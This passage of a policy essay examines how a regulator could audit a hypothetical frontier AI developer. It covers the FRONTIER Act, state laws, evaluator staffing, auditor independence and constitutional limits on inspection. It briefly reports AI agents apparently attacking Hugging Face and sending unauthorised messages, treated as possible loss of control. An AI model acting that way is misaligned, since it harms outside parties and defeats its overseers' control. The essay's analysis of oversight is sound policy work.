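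A verifier could also find problems that Oxbow isn't clearly required to fix. Suppose it finds that Oxbow's safeguards are poor but disaster isn't close. The verifier recommends corrections, and Oxbow has to reply within 14 days and tell the government what it intends to do. The bill lists failure to reply as a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but not failure to make the corrections. The Commerce Department's rules would have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might make the corrections mandatory. Otherwise, the main pressure on Oxbow to make them would come from publication.

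### State laws, rival drafts and the new Congress

In return for national rules, section 9 would bar states from setting their own requirements for developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

The federal bill, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would improve on California's rules for incident reports. Its list of critical incidents closely resembles California's, but loss of control and theft of model weights would count even if no one was killed or injured. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so with a 72-hour deadline its report would have been due on 23 July. It might have been due earlier, because an OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messaging in May, which could count as "loss of control"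 since the bill doesn't define the term.

As drafted, the override would take effect on enactment, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the channel for federal reports. Developers could therefore go up to six months without having to report most incidents to either level of government. More seriously, states could no longer require access to models, weights or training data for audits of catastrophic risk. If the federal verifiers proved too weak, New York couldn't pass a bill like A. 11636 to compensate.

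Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relies partly on Politico's reporting, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, assess developers periodically and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The draft uses the same numerical thresholds for a catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act but lists a narrower set of causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The biggest difference is that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one.

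A judge is a safeguard against political misuse, and Anthropic has reason to want one. CNA reports that the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The FRONTIER Act also lets federal officials, including the president, restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, although the company wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

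In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer told lawmakers that the company supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Two leading developers accept outside evaluators in principle, so the argument in Congress is mostly about who may stop a model and how a federal law would affect the states.

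Still, the bill's passage is uncertain. It went to two House committees in July, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. By November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

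The next Congress will be friendlier to regulation. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They also cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which would fix the bill's worst effect on the states. It would also require more incident reports and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. These changes may lose Republican votes that the bill needs. Democrats are four short of the 60 senators required to end a filibuster and far from the two-thirds needed in both houses to overcome a veto. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces".

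### Oxbow's first day

| Law or bill | Who may look | At what | Trigger | How soon | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission and its experts | Documents, then the model, up to an employee's access | Insufficient documents, or a systemic risk to investigate | By the Commission's deadline | Fines, required safeguards, withdrawal |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No outside inspector | The developer's own reports | Size; for most incidents, death, injury or catastrophe | Every three months; 15 days after an incident | Fines |
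| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | No outside inspector | The developer's own reports | Size, or an incident | 72 hours after an incident | Fines |
| New York A. 11636 (bill) | A verifier the developer hires | Unredacted documents and other necessary materials | Size | Once a year | A public summary |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) (bill) | An auditor the developer hires | Records, staff and systems | Size | Once a year | A redacted public report |
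| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (bill) | A licensed verifier | The same, unredacted | Greater size | On request | A report to government, and referral in an emergency |

In Europe, the official should already have heard of Oxbow's model, because the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. This is the closest AI law has come to the nuclear rule on early design information. On the first day she could request documents and begin consulting the board about an evaluation. She might well see the weights before the release, though not that day.

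Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Oxbow's lawyers might reply that the Act governs companies that put a model on the market, and that Oxbow won't do so for ten weeks. They would have a better case if Oxbow kept the model for its own engineers and never sold it.

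In California, she could read Oxbow's framework and its latest quarterly summary, which might predate the finished model. The report on the model isn't due until release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the official's powers would depend on Oxbow's size. Suppose Oxbow has spent $3 billion on AI over three years and has enough revenue to count as large. It would have had to hire an auditor within 90 days of qualifying. Since a company can qualify as soon as it starts training, the auditor might already be at work, but the official could read only reports, mostly about whether Oxbow keeps its own rules. If Oxbow were very large, she could read a verifier's unredacted findings that morning and order a new assessment by the afternoon, on the ground that a newly finished model is a significant change in risk. The verifier, rather than the official, would still examine the model.

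None of this ensures that the evidence still exists, and even an inspector with an employee's access can't read logs that Oxbow has deleted. The FRONTIER Act would make very large developers and their verifiers keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but an agent's transcript that no verifier has looked at isn't supporting material. Article 92 and its implementing regulation don't require developers to keep logs or checkpoints for a future evaluation either. Under the FRONTIER Act, the easiest place to add a duty to keep logs would be the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, because the Commerce Department would write those by regulation and large developers would have to follow them.

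## The staff, computing power and independence behind a right to audit

A New York City law passed in 2021 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit and publish the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, could find only around 20 employers in the city that had done so. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state comptroller later examined the city's enforcement and found inconsistent handling of complaints, little proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of the audits. The law itself was also weak, since it never required an employer to stop using a biased tool, but even a stronger law would have needed somebody to enforce it.

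The official in charge of Oxbow could have the same trouble. She may have a right to see the weights and every log, but with ten weeks until release and nobody to examine them, the right is of little use.

### What she needs before she writes to Oxbow

Qualified people are the hardest resource to find. Most researchers who could evaluate a frontier model work for the companies that build them, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that special hiring powers would let an agency recruit faster but wouldn't let it match private-sector pay. An agency will also have to hire people from the developers and will lose some of them back to industry, so it needs rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods from the start.

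Many of an inspector's tasks don't require an AI researcher, though. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of a model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Tests of the model need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. Checks on logging, access controls and incident response mostly use ordinary IT and security skills, and governance audits need even less technical expertise. These are judgements about auditors inside a company, but they suggest that the official could staff much of an Oxbow inspection from existing professions.

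Some of her staff will need security clearances, which can take months. To judge whether Oxbow's model would help someone build a biological weapon, they may have to know which steps a weapon-maker finds difficult, and governments classify much of that information. They would also need a classified computing environment that can run the model. Khan notes that the United States has the relevant intelligence but lacks a workable way to pass it to model evaluators.

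Khan thinks computing power is a smaller problem than staff, because running a finished model costs far less than training one. That is probably right for a standard set of tests, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on free credits from OpenAI just to read the transcripts. An inspector who depends on the company being inspected for computing power can continue only as long as the company provides it.

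An auditor also needs test methods that both sides accept, and these don't exist for several of the worst risks. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that accuracy gets worse as systems become more complex. Khan finds no accepted measure of loss of control, or of how far AI is speeding up its own development. Agreeing on definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

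There has been some progress on secure connections. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind let an outside evaluator test a model without Google seeing the test prompts. A regulator could have such a connection built and checked well before needing it.

### What evaluators have now

Public and private evaluators publish different kinds of figures, and several are one or two years old, so the figures give only a rough idea of scale.

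| Evaluator | Published resources | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under its earlier name | Up to $10 million from Congress | 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | 2025 |
| European AI Office | More than 125 staff of all kinds | 2025 |
| METR | A $17 million philanthropic grant | 2024 |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | $7.5 million raised of $13 million sought, to cover 14 staff | 2026 |

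The AVERI figures come from The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Miles Brundage, *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, founded AVERI to promote outside audits.

Of the three public bodies, only the British one looks well equipped for technical testing. The European AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but its staff also include lawyers, economists and people who promote AI research. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that continuous access to one developer costs several million dollars a year, so $10 million would cover two or three companies. Khan reads a House draft from June 2026 as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, which would be a real change if Congress kept paying it. A single large grant would help less, because good evaluators are unlikely to leave secure jobs for an agency that may shrink next year.

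Private evaluators can't easily fill the gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the government to rely on outside evaluators, but considers METR the closest to a complete investigator and most of the rest far from ready.

### When the evaluator misses the deadline

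In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers of the most capable models to let CAISI evaluate those models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If it didn't finish by a legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. In an analysis published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models, which would make it weakest when the agency was busiest.

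This could happen to an agency that looks adequately staffed. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come roughly every 110 days. At that pace, five developers would each contribute to a total of about 17 models a year. Suppose each evaluation takes eight people six weeks, and the deadline is also six weeks. The agency then needs 17 × 8 × 6 = 816 person-weeks a year, or about 18 people working 46 weeks each.

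But if four developers each finish a model in the same week, she needs 32 people. With 18, she can test only two of the models, and the other two are released untested. A developer that wants to avoid testing could time its release for such a week.

OpenAI said that the requirement should begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. This covers the first year but not a later budget cut or wave of resignations. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could instead trigger a time-limited extension. The developer would then be delayed by the agency's understaffing, and if extensions became routine, the right to inspect would start to work like a licensing requirement. A short extension, available once per model, seems a tolerable compromise. Either way, the law should let the official finish the audit after release, because her findings will still matter to everyone who uses the model.

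### Who pays the auditor and who picks one

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hires and pays its own auditor. Illinois will require large developers to do this from 2028, and OpenAI picked its own assessors in November. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor laws, sees a possible conflict of interest in these contracts, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

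Critics usually cite the credit-rating agencies, which banks paid to rate bundles of loans before the 2008 crash. Scholl explains in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency lost business immediately if it was strict, but might not suffer for being lenient until years later.

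Some evaluators avoid part of this problem. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits. It still needs developers to give it access.

A second arrangement adds a government licence for auditors. The developer still pays the auditor and usually chooses it, but only from an approved list. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* for a version in which private regulators compete to oversee AI companies while the government sets the goals. They want to combine technical skill that legislatures lack with public control over questions of value. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers for the largest developers. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws that set standards for such verifiers and create a registry of evaluators.

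Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that to spot a lenient verifier, a government would need much of the expertise it was trying to do without. The rating agencies had government approval too. Leicht answers this general worry by arguing that overseeing evaluators is still easier than overseeing the training of frontier models. He has a point, since a small public team could repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests and compare the results. But licensing would still only reduce the need for public experts, not remove it.

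The third option is for the government to do the work itself. Khan argues that private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to handle, as with cloud software sold to federal agencies. With only about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. Leicht disagrees because he thinks CAISI lacks the political backing for this, rival departments are fighting over AI policy, and stationing officials inside private companies is too intrusive. His last concern is plausible. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's June suspension, then lifted them after informal negotiations.

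These options tie together who pays the auditor and who chooses it, but a legislature could separate the two. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and the regulator could use it to assign each of them an auditor. Oxbow would bear the cost but couldn't pick a lenient auditor. This looks better than the first two arrangements, because the rating agencies' worst incentive came from the bank's freedom to go to another agency.

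But pooled money doesn't guarantee tough oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry and modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerages. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* reports that member firms paid FINRA $958.8 million in regulatory revenue in 2024. It also cites a study of FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013, which found that only 18 investment bankers were sanctioned, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered offering.

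Weil would give the job to insurers. If developers had to carry liability insurance, an insurer that misjudged Oxbow's safety would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to inspect carefully. But this fails for extreme catastrophes, the risks the official most wants to inspect for, because they could bankrupt any insurer. Weil concedes this and wants public oversight of those risks to continue.

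### The examiners who worked inside the banks

American bank supervision is a useful test of embedded evaluators, because examiners have worked inside the largest banks for decades. Before 2008, the banks neither chose nor paid for the Federal Reserve's examiners, who had a legal right to see almost anything.

Continuous monitoring can reveal risks, but regulators still have to follow up on them. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that New York Fed examiners had identified risks in that office through continuous monitoring several years before the losses. A Federal Reserve team recommended a full examination of the office in 2009, but the New York Fed never carried one out.

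William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and a former banker, to review the New York Fed's conduct in the years before the financial crisis and find out what had gone wrong. Beim's 2009 report drew on interviews with staff and bankers, and described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, were afraid to speak up and softened their findings to reach a consensus. Supervisors needed a steady flow of information from the banks, and many believed they would get more of it by avoiding confrontation.

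The recordings of Carmen Segarra suggest that some of this culture lasted. The New York Fed assigned her to Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed her about seven months later. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. She had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, including some in which colleagues discussed how gently to raise a concern with Goldman. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her over her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit. Her recordings fit Beim's account, but one examiner's recordings can't show how the whole institution behaved.

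This history weakens one of Leicht's arguments. He expects evaluators to become more adversarial once the government mandates their access, because they will no longer need an invitation. A mandate should help, but the bank examiners had one and still deferred, because even with a right to information they relied on helpful people at the bank to learn which documents to ask for. At Oxbow, where the engineers may be the only people who understand the system, evaluators could be more tempted to stay friendly.

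Leicht acknowledges the danger and suggests rotating evaluators, using more organisations and having the government oversee them. Rotation would mean that each new evaluator has to learn Oxbow's systems from scratch. The regulator could also give the raw evidence to a second team that never visits Oxbow, and let any evaluator record a dissent that her managers can't remove. JPMorgan's case suggests that when nobody carries out an examination an evaluator recommended, somebody should have to explain why in writing.

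### Three objections to building the capacity

Scholl fears that audits will reassure people who ought to stay worried. He thinks competition among auditors will reward speed and low cost, and that penalties will be too small to prevent this. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000. His objection is strong when a weak audit ends in a simple pass, but weaker when the report lists what the auditor tested, what the company withheld and when the findings expire. Readers may still skip that list, though, and advertisers will leave it out.

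A second worry is that audits protect large companies from small rivals. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage of inspectors would have the same effect as a ban. Khan similarly compares audit requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier class.

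The fee shouldn't deter many companies. Three annual audits at $1 million each would add 0.3% to the $1 billion of AI spending that brings a developer under the FRONTIER Act's audit rule. A nine-month wait could do much more damage to a young company if its investors or customers insisted on seeing the audit first. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the assessor market every year, including its capacity and barriers to entry. These studies would reveal a shortage of assessors but wouldn't fix it. Public evaluators could help by reserving some places for new developers.

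The third objection is about which harms get attention. In Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Miranda Bogen and her co-authors warn that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The paper also notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). For example, audits aimed at catastrophic risk could miss a hiring tool that may already be rejecting qualified applicants.

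Defenders of the narrow focus can answer that a new agency shouldn't try to do everything at once. Khan accepts that a short list of severe risks is easier to administer in principle, though nobody can yet measure two of the risks on OpenAI's list. She also calls the focus convenient for developers, because it leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, which create most of the ongoing compliance costs.

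The two kinds of audit can use different staff. Since measuring a fairness gap requires little access to a model's internals, an agency could test for discrimination without clearances, classified computers or a desk at Oxbow. That work would still need its own budget, or its staff would be reassigned after the next alarming cyberattack.

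## How much access is reasonable to demand without proof of danger

Suppose the official has the staff, the computers and a statute that lets her inspect Oxbow's model, but the company refuses her access. Its lawyers say the demand is unlawful because nobody has shown the model to be dangerous. No court appears to have ruled on a compulsory audit of a frontier model, so both sides would have to argue from cases about flats, hotels, pesticides and lobster boats.

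### Inspection without suspicion

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant to search a house, and a warrant requires probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of wrongdoing. If regulators had to meet the same standard, American law would rule out most early access to AI models.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court of the City and County of San Francisco* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that housing inspectors needed a warrant to enter a flat without the tenant's consent, but that a judge could issue one without any reason to suspect that particular flat. San Francisco had charged a tenant who refused to let inspectors in without a warrant. According to the passage quoted in Casebriefs' entry on the case, it was enough for the inspection to meet "reasonable legislative or administrative standards", such as the time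 since the last visit or the type of building. The justices noted that inspectors can't see faulty wiring from the street, and that the occupant may not know about it either. Supporters of AI audits make much the same argument about dangerous capabilities.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) extended the warrant requirement to private business premises, and *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied it to workplace safety inspections. An inspector could get a warrant by showing that she had picked the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. For AI, such a plan might call for inspecting every model above a certain training threshold within four weeks of the end of training. Oxbow would be on the list because of its model's size, without anyone having to accuse it of anything.

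The most useful case for drafting an access law is the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck down the duty to show the records, by five votes to four, because operators could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty.

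This requirement is easy to meet. The officer can write the demand herself, on a simple form, without probable cause. A review happens only if the operator objects, and an officer who suspects that someone will alter the records can guard them until the hearing. The official could therefore send Oxbow a letter listing what she wants to see. Oxbow would have a week to object to an administrative judge, and the law would bar it from deleting anything in the meantime. This would fit within the ten weeks before release.

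She wouldn't lose the advantage of surprise either. The majority in *Patel* pointed out that inspectors can get a warrant without telling the business first. An unannounced visit would be a good way to check that Oxbow's customers use the same model it gave her to test.

This kind of search must have a main purpose other than ordinary crime-fighting. If safety inspectors routinely passed Oxbow's files to prosecutors, the company could argue that the audit was a criminal search conducted under less strict rules.

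### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

Some businesses get less protection from warrantless searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the trade was "closely regulated", so its owners could expect little privacy. Even then, the government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion about as well as a warrant would.

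Before *Patel*, the Supreme Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. The majority refused to add hotels because they were not "intrinsically dangerous" and because the rules on business licences, taxes and sanitation that hotels follow also apply to many other firms. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little reads the decision as narrowing the exception for closely regulated industries.

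Frontier AI would probably fail this test today. The state laws in force mostly require developers to write reports, and the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed. The government would also have trouble showing that the industry is intrinsically dangerous before inspecting it. Early access was meant to solve this circular problem, but it would return as a constitutional question.

Reserving rights early might help over time. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the justices observed that if an industry could count as closely regulated only through a long history of regulation, a new and hazardous one such as nuclear power never would. Courts also consider how extensive the rules are, whether other jurisdictions have similar ones, and the potential threat to the public, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary of a case about a Kansas kennel. The Tenth Circuit (2024) sent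 that case back to a lower court to decide whether the kennel was closely regulated. Ten years of registration and regular inspections would give the government a better argument than it has now, at least against companies that entered the business knowing the rules.

But an industry's first inspection law can't be what makes that industry closely regulated. In *Patel*, the majority thought Los Angeles wise not to argue that the disputed ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. If that argument worked, a government could remove a company's privacy by announcing that it would inspect.

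Lawyers disagree about how far the exception should reach. Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026) describes a rule in ten East Coast states that requires federally licensed lobster boats to carry a GPS device. The device records a boat's position every minute it is in the water, even on personal trips. Frank Thompson, a Maine lobsterman, sued. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him in November 2025 in an opinion reprinted in the *Thompson Appendix* (2026). The court held that the state had to show a need to search without warrants but did not have to choose the least intrusive way to search.

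That ruling is weaker support for AI inspections than it looks, because Thompson had conceded in the lower court that lobstering was closely regulated, and the appeals court wouldn't let him withdraw the concession. The Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal on 5 October 2026 (AP, *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*), which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could now copy the scheme and track people indefinitely. Courts still reject some inspection schemes. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* describes one that failed because it gave officers too much discretion, though the foundation also represented Thompson and is not a neutral source.

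The official can avoid most of this dispute because the ordinary rule already lets her inspect without suspicion, provided she completes a form and goes through an occasional hearing. A legislature that claimed the *Burger* exception for AI would take on a large legal risk to save her very little time.

### When access takes property

Oxbow's lawyers would next cite the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that California had taken farmers' right to keep people off their land by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It did not matter that the organisers were private citizens, so a law that sends in a private auditor raises the same issue as one that sends an official.

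The majority protected ordinary inspections. Landowners have traditionally had no right to keep out an official making a reasonable search, so a search that satisfies the Fourth Amendment doesn't take anything from them. The government may also require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit, licence or registration. The union visits didn't qualify because they were unrelated to any risk the farms posed to the public.

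Registration under an AI law might meet that second exception, but Oxbow could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). In that case, the Court held that selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could exchange for a share of the crop. Oxbow would argue that training a model is not a special benefit either. The government is safer relying on the first exception, which gives it another reason to include a hearing and neutral criteria.

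Trade secrets raise a different problem, because an inspector can destroy their value without entering Oxbow's premises. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that AI developers depend on trade secrecy more than most companies. Copyright law may not cover a model's weights, since a mathematical process produced them, and patents cover only some innovations. A company permanently loses a trade secret once the public learns it.

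The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The chemical company Monsanto had sent the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides under several versions of the law, and the outcome depended on what each had promised:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
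| October 1972 to September 1978 | Trade secrets would stay confidential | Yes |
| After September 1978 | The agency could use and disclose data on stated terms | No |

In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms and could decide whether registering a pesticide was worth accepting them. The terms also had to be rationally related to a legitimate public interest, so advance warning alone would not justify every demand the agency might make.

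Courts are less tolerant of laws that make secrets public and offer nothing in return. Musser recounts that the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. One of the two judges in the majority thought publication destroyed the property completely, while the other applied a looser test that weighs economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Musser advises legislators to provide a compensation procedure, such as the arbitration available in *Monsanto*, so that one successful claim doesn't invalidate the whole statute.

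He also suggests that the law should not promise permanent secrecy. That would reduce the government's exposure, but it would frighten a company that is about to open its most valuable files. A better version would promise confidentiality for weights and training methods, and state from the start which findings officials may publish. Some scholars would still object that, under the "unconstitutional conditions" doctrine, a government can't require a company to give up its property rights to get a licence.

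### What states learned from Dartmouth College

American states began warning companies two centuries ago that they might later change the companies' charters. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature rewrote the charter of Dartmouth College to put it under state control. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract, and that the Constitution stopped the state from changing it without the college's consent. Justice Joseph Story added in a separate opinion that a state could keep the power to amend a charter if it said so when granting the charter.

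States followed this suggestion and wrote such clauses into individual charters, and later into their general company laws and constitutions. A railway that accepted a charter with one of these clauses couldn't claim breach of contract when the legislature capped its fares thirty years later. But in *Shields v. Ohio* (1877), which upheld a fare cap, the Court said that changes had to be reasonable, made in good faith and consistent with the purpose of the original charter.

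A legislature could do something similar for AI without changing anyone's charter. It could declare that anyone who trains a model above a certain size must allow inspection on listed terms. Oxbow would then know those terms before it spent money on its next model, but it could fairly complain that it had no such notice for the model it finished last week.

That complaint has already come up in an AI case. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, covers systems that companies released before the legislature passed it. This is a good reason to pass an access law early, even if officials won't use it for years.

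Notice has limits, though. A clause reserving "any access the regulator may later want" would give Oxbow almost no idea of what to expect. A reserved power is also a defense only against claims about broken contracts or upset expectations, and it doesn't change the company's protection against unreasonable searches.

### Inspection and compelled speech

An order to publish is legally riskier than an order to admit an inspector, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block AB 2013 on property and speech grounds. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge found the property claim too general because xAI hadn't identified which of its secrets the summaries would expose (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries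 without apparent difficulty.

xAI came closer on speech. The order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), found a "distinct possibility" that the company would win, but not a likelihood. The judge used a test for commercial speech under which a rule must directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary. xAI appealed, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief supports the state's side by arguing that such laws weaken large companies' control over information. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision later in the year.

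Keeping a report confidential doesn't always avoid the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online companies write confidential reports for the state on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The judges objected that the state was making companies give opinions on a contested subject. The official therefore has a stronger legal position when she reads Oxbow's logs and runs her own tests than when she orders it to write an essay on its model's dangers to society. Documents that record facts, such as how much computing power a training run used, fall between the two.

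Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment may protect models or their outputs to some degree but doesn't rule out regulating them. They examine licensing and restrictions on research, which are much heavier burdens than inspection.

### Proportionality in Europe

European courts organise the same concerns into a test called proportionality. The Treaty on European Union applies it to the EU's own actions, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies it to limits on rights. The Court of Justice gave the standard version in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about hormones in cattle. A measure must be suitable for its aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no other suitable option is less burdensome. Its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

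Suppose the European Commission wants to know whether Oxbow's model can plan a cyberattack. Demanding the company's payroll would be unsuitable because it wouldn't help answer the question. Demanding a copy of the weights would be unnecessary if tests on Oxbow's own servers worked equally well. An evaluation that was both suitable and necessary could still be disproportionate if it shut down the company's research for months to settle a minor doubt.

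The second step is stricter than American law. Under European law, Thompson could have argued that a signal every ten minutes would serve the state just as well, and the government would have had to answer that argument.

The competition case *Roquette Frères* (2002) shows how the test works for inspections of companies. The European Commission wanted French officials to help it search a company that it suspected of joining a cartel. The Court of Justice held that the national court had to check that the search was neither arbitrary nor disproportionate. The Commission had to explain why it had reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it did not have to hand over the underlying evidence.

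Oxbow might cite *Roquette Frères* to argue that European law requires suspicion after all. But that case concerned a forced search for proof that a company had broken the law, not routine supervision. The European Central Bank inspects the banks it supervises without suspecting them of anything. An evaluation of systemic risk under the AI Act looks more like one of these inspections, and a developer that refuses it faces a fine rather than forced entry. If officials did force their way into Oxbow's data centre, they would find it much harder to avoid the protections in *Roquette Frères*.

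*Deutsche Bahn* (2015) limits what inspectors may search for. The Commission was inspecting the German railway company over the price of electricity for trains. It had told its inspectors beforehand about a separate complaint against one of the company's subsidiaries, and they came across documents about that too. The Court annulled the two later inspections prompted by those documents. Inspectors may act on something they discover by accident, but they can't use one inspection to look for evidence in another case. The Court accepted that no judge had approved the inspection beforehand, because the company could get a full review afterwards.

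Evaluators testing Oxbow's model for cyber capabilities shouldn't be briefed beforehand on a copyright complaint.

### Six conditions

Slobogin (2023), a legal scholar, argues that courts should use the principles of administrative law to decide whether a search without suspicion is reasonable. Judges would then focus less on what Oxbow has done and more on whether the legislature authorised the programme and whether officials apply it evenly. The American and European cases suggest six conditions that such a programme should meet.

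| Condition | Where it comes from | What it would mean at Oxbow |
|---|---|---|
| Defined purpose | *Deutsche Bahn*; the American rule against disguised criminal searches | The official's letter names the risk or safety claim she is checking |
| Limited scope | *Barlow's*, *Burger* | The same schedule for every developer above the threshold, and a list of systems and records |
| Least intrusive means | EU law; the First Circuit didn't require it | Tests on Oxbow's servers before any request for a copy |
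| Confidentiality | *Monsanto* | Named readers, and a list of what officials may publish |
| Review | *Patel*, *Roquette Frères* | A hearing before any penalty, with deletion frozen until the decision |
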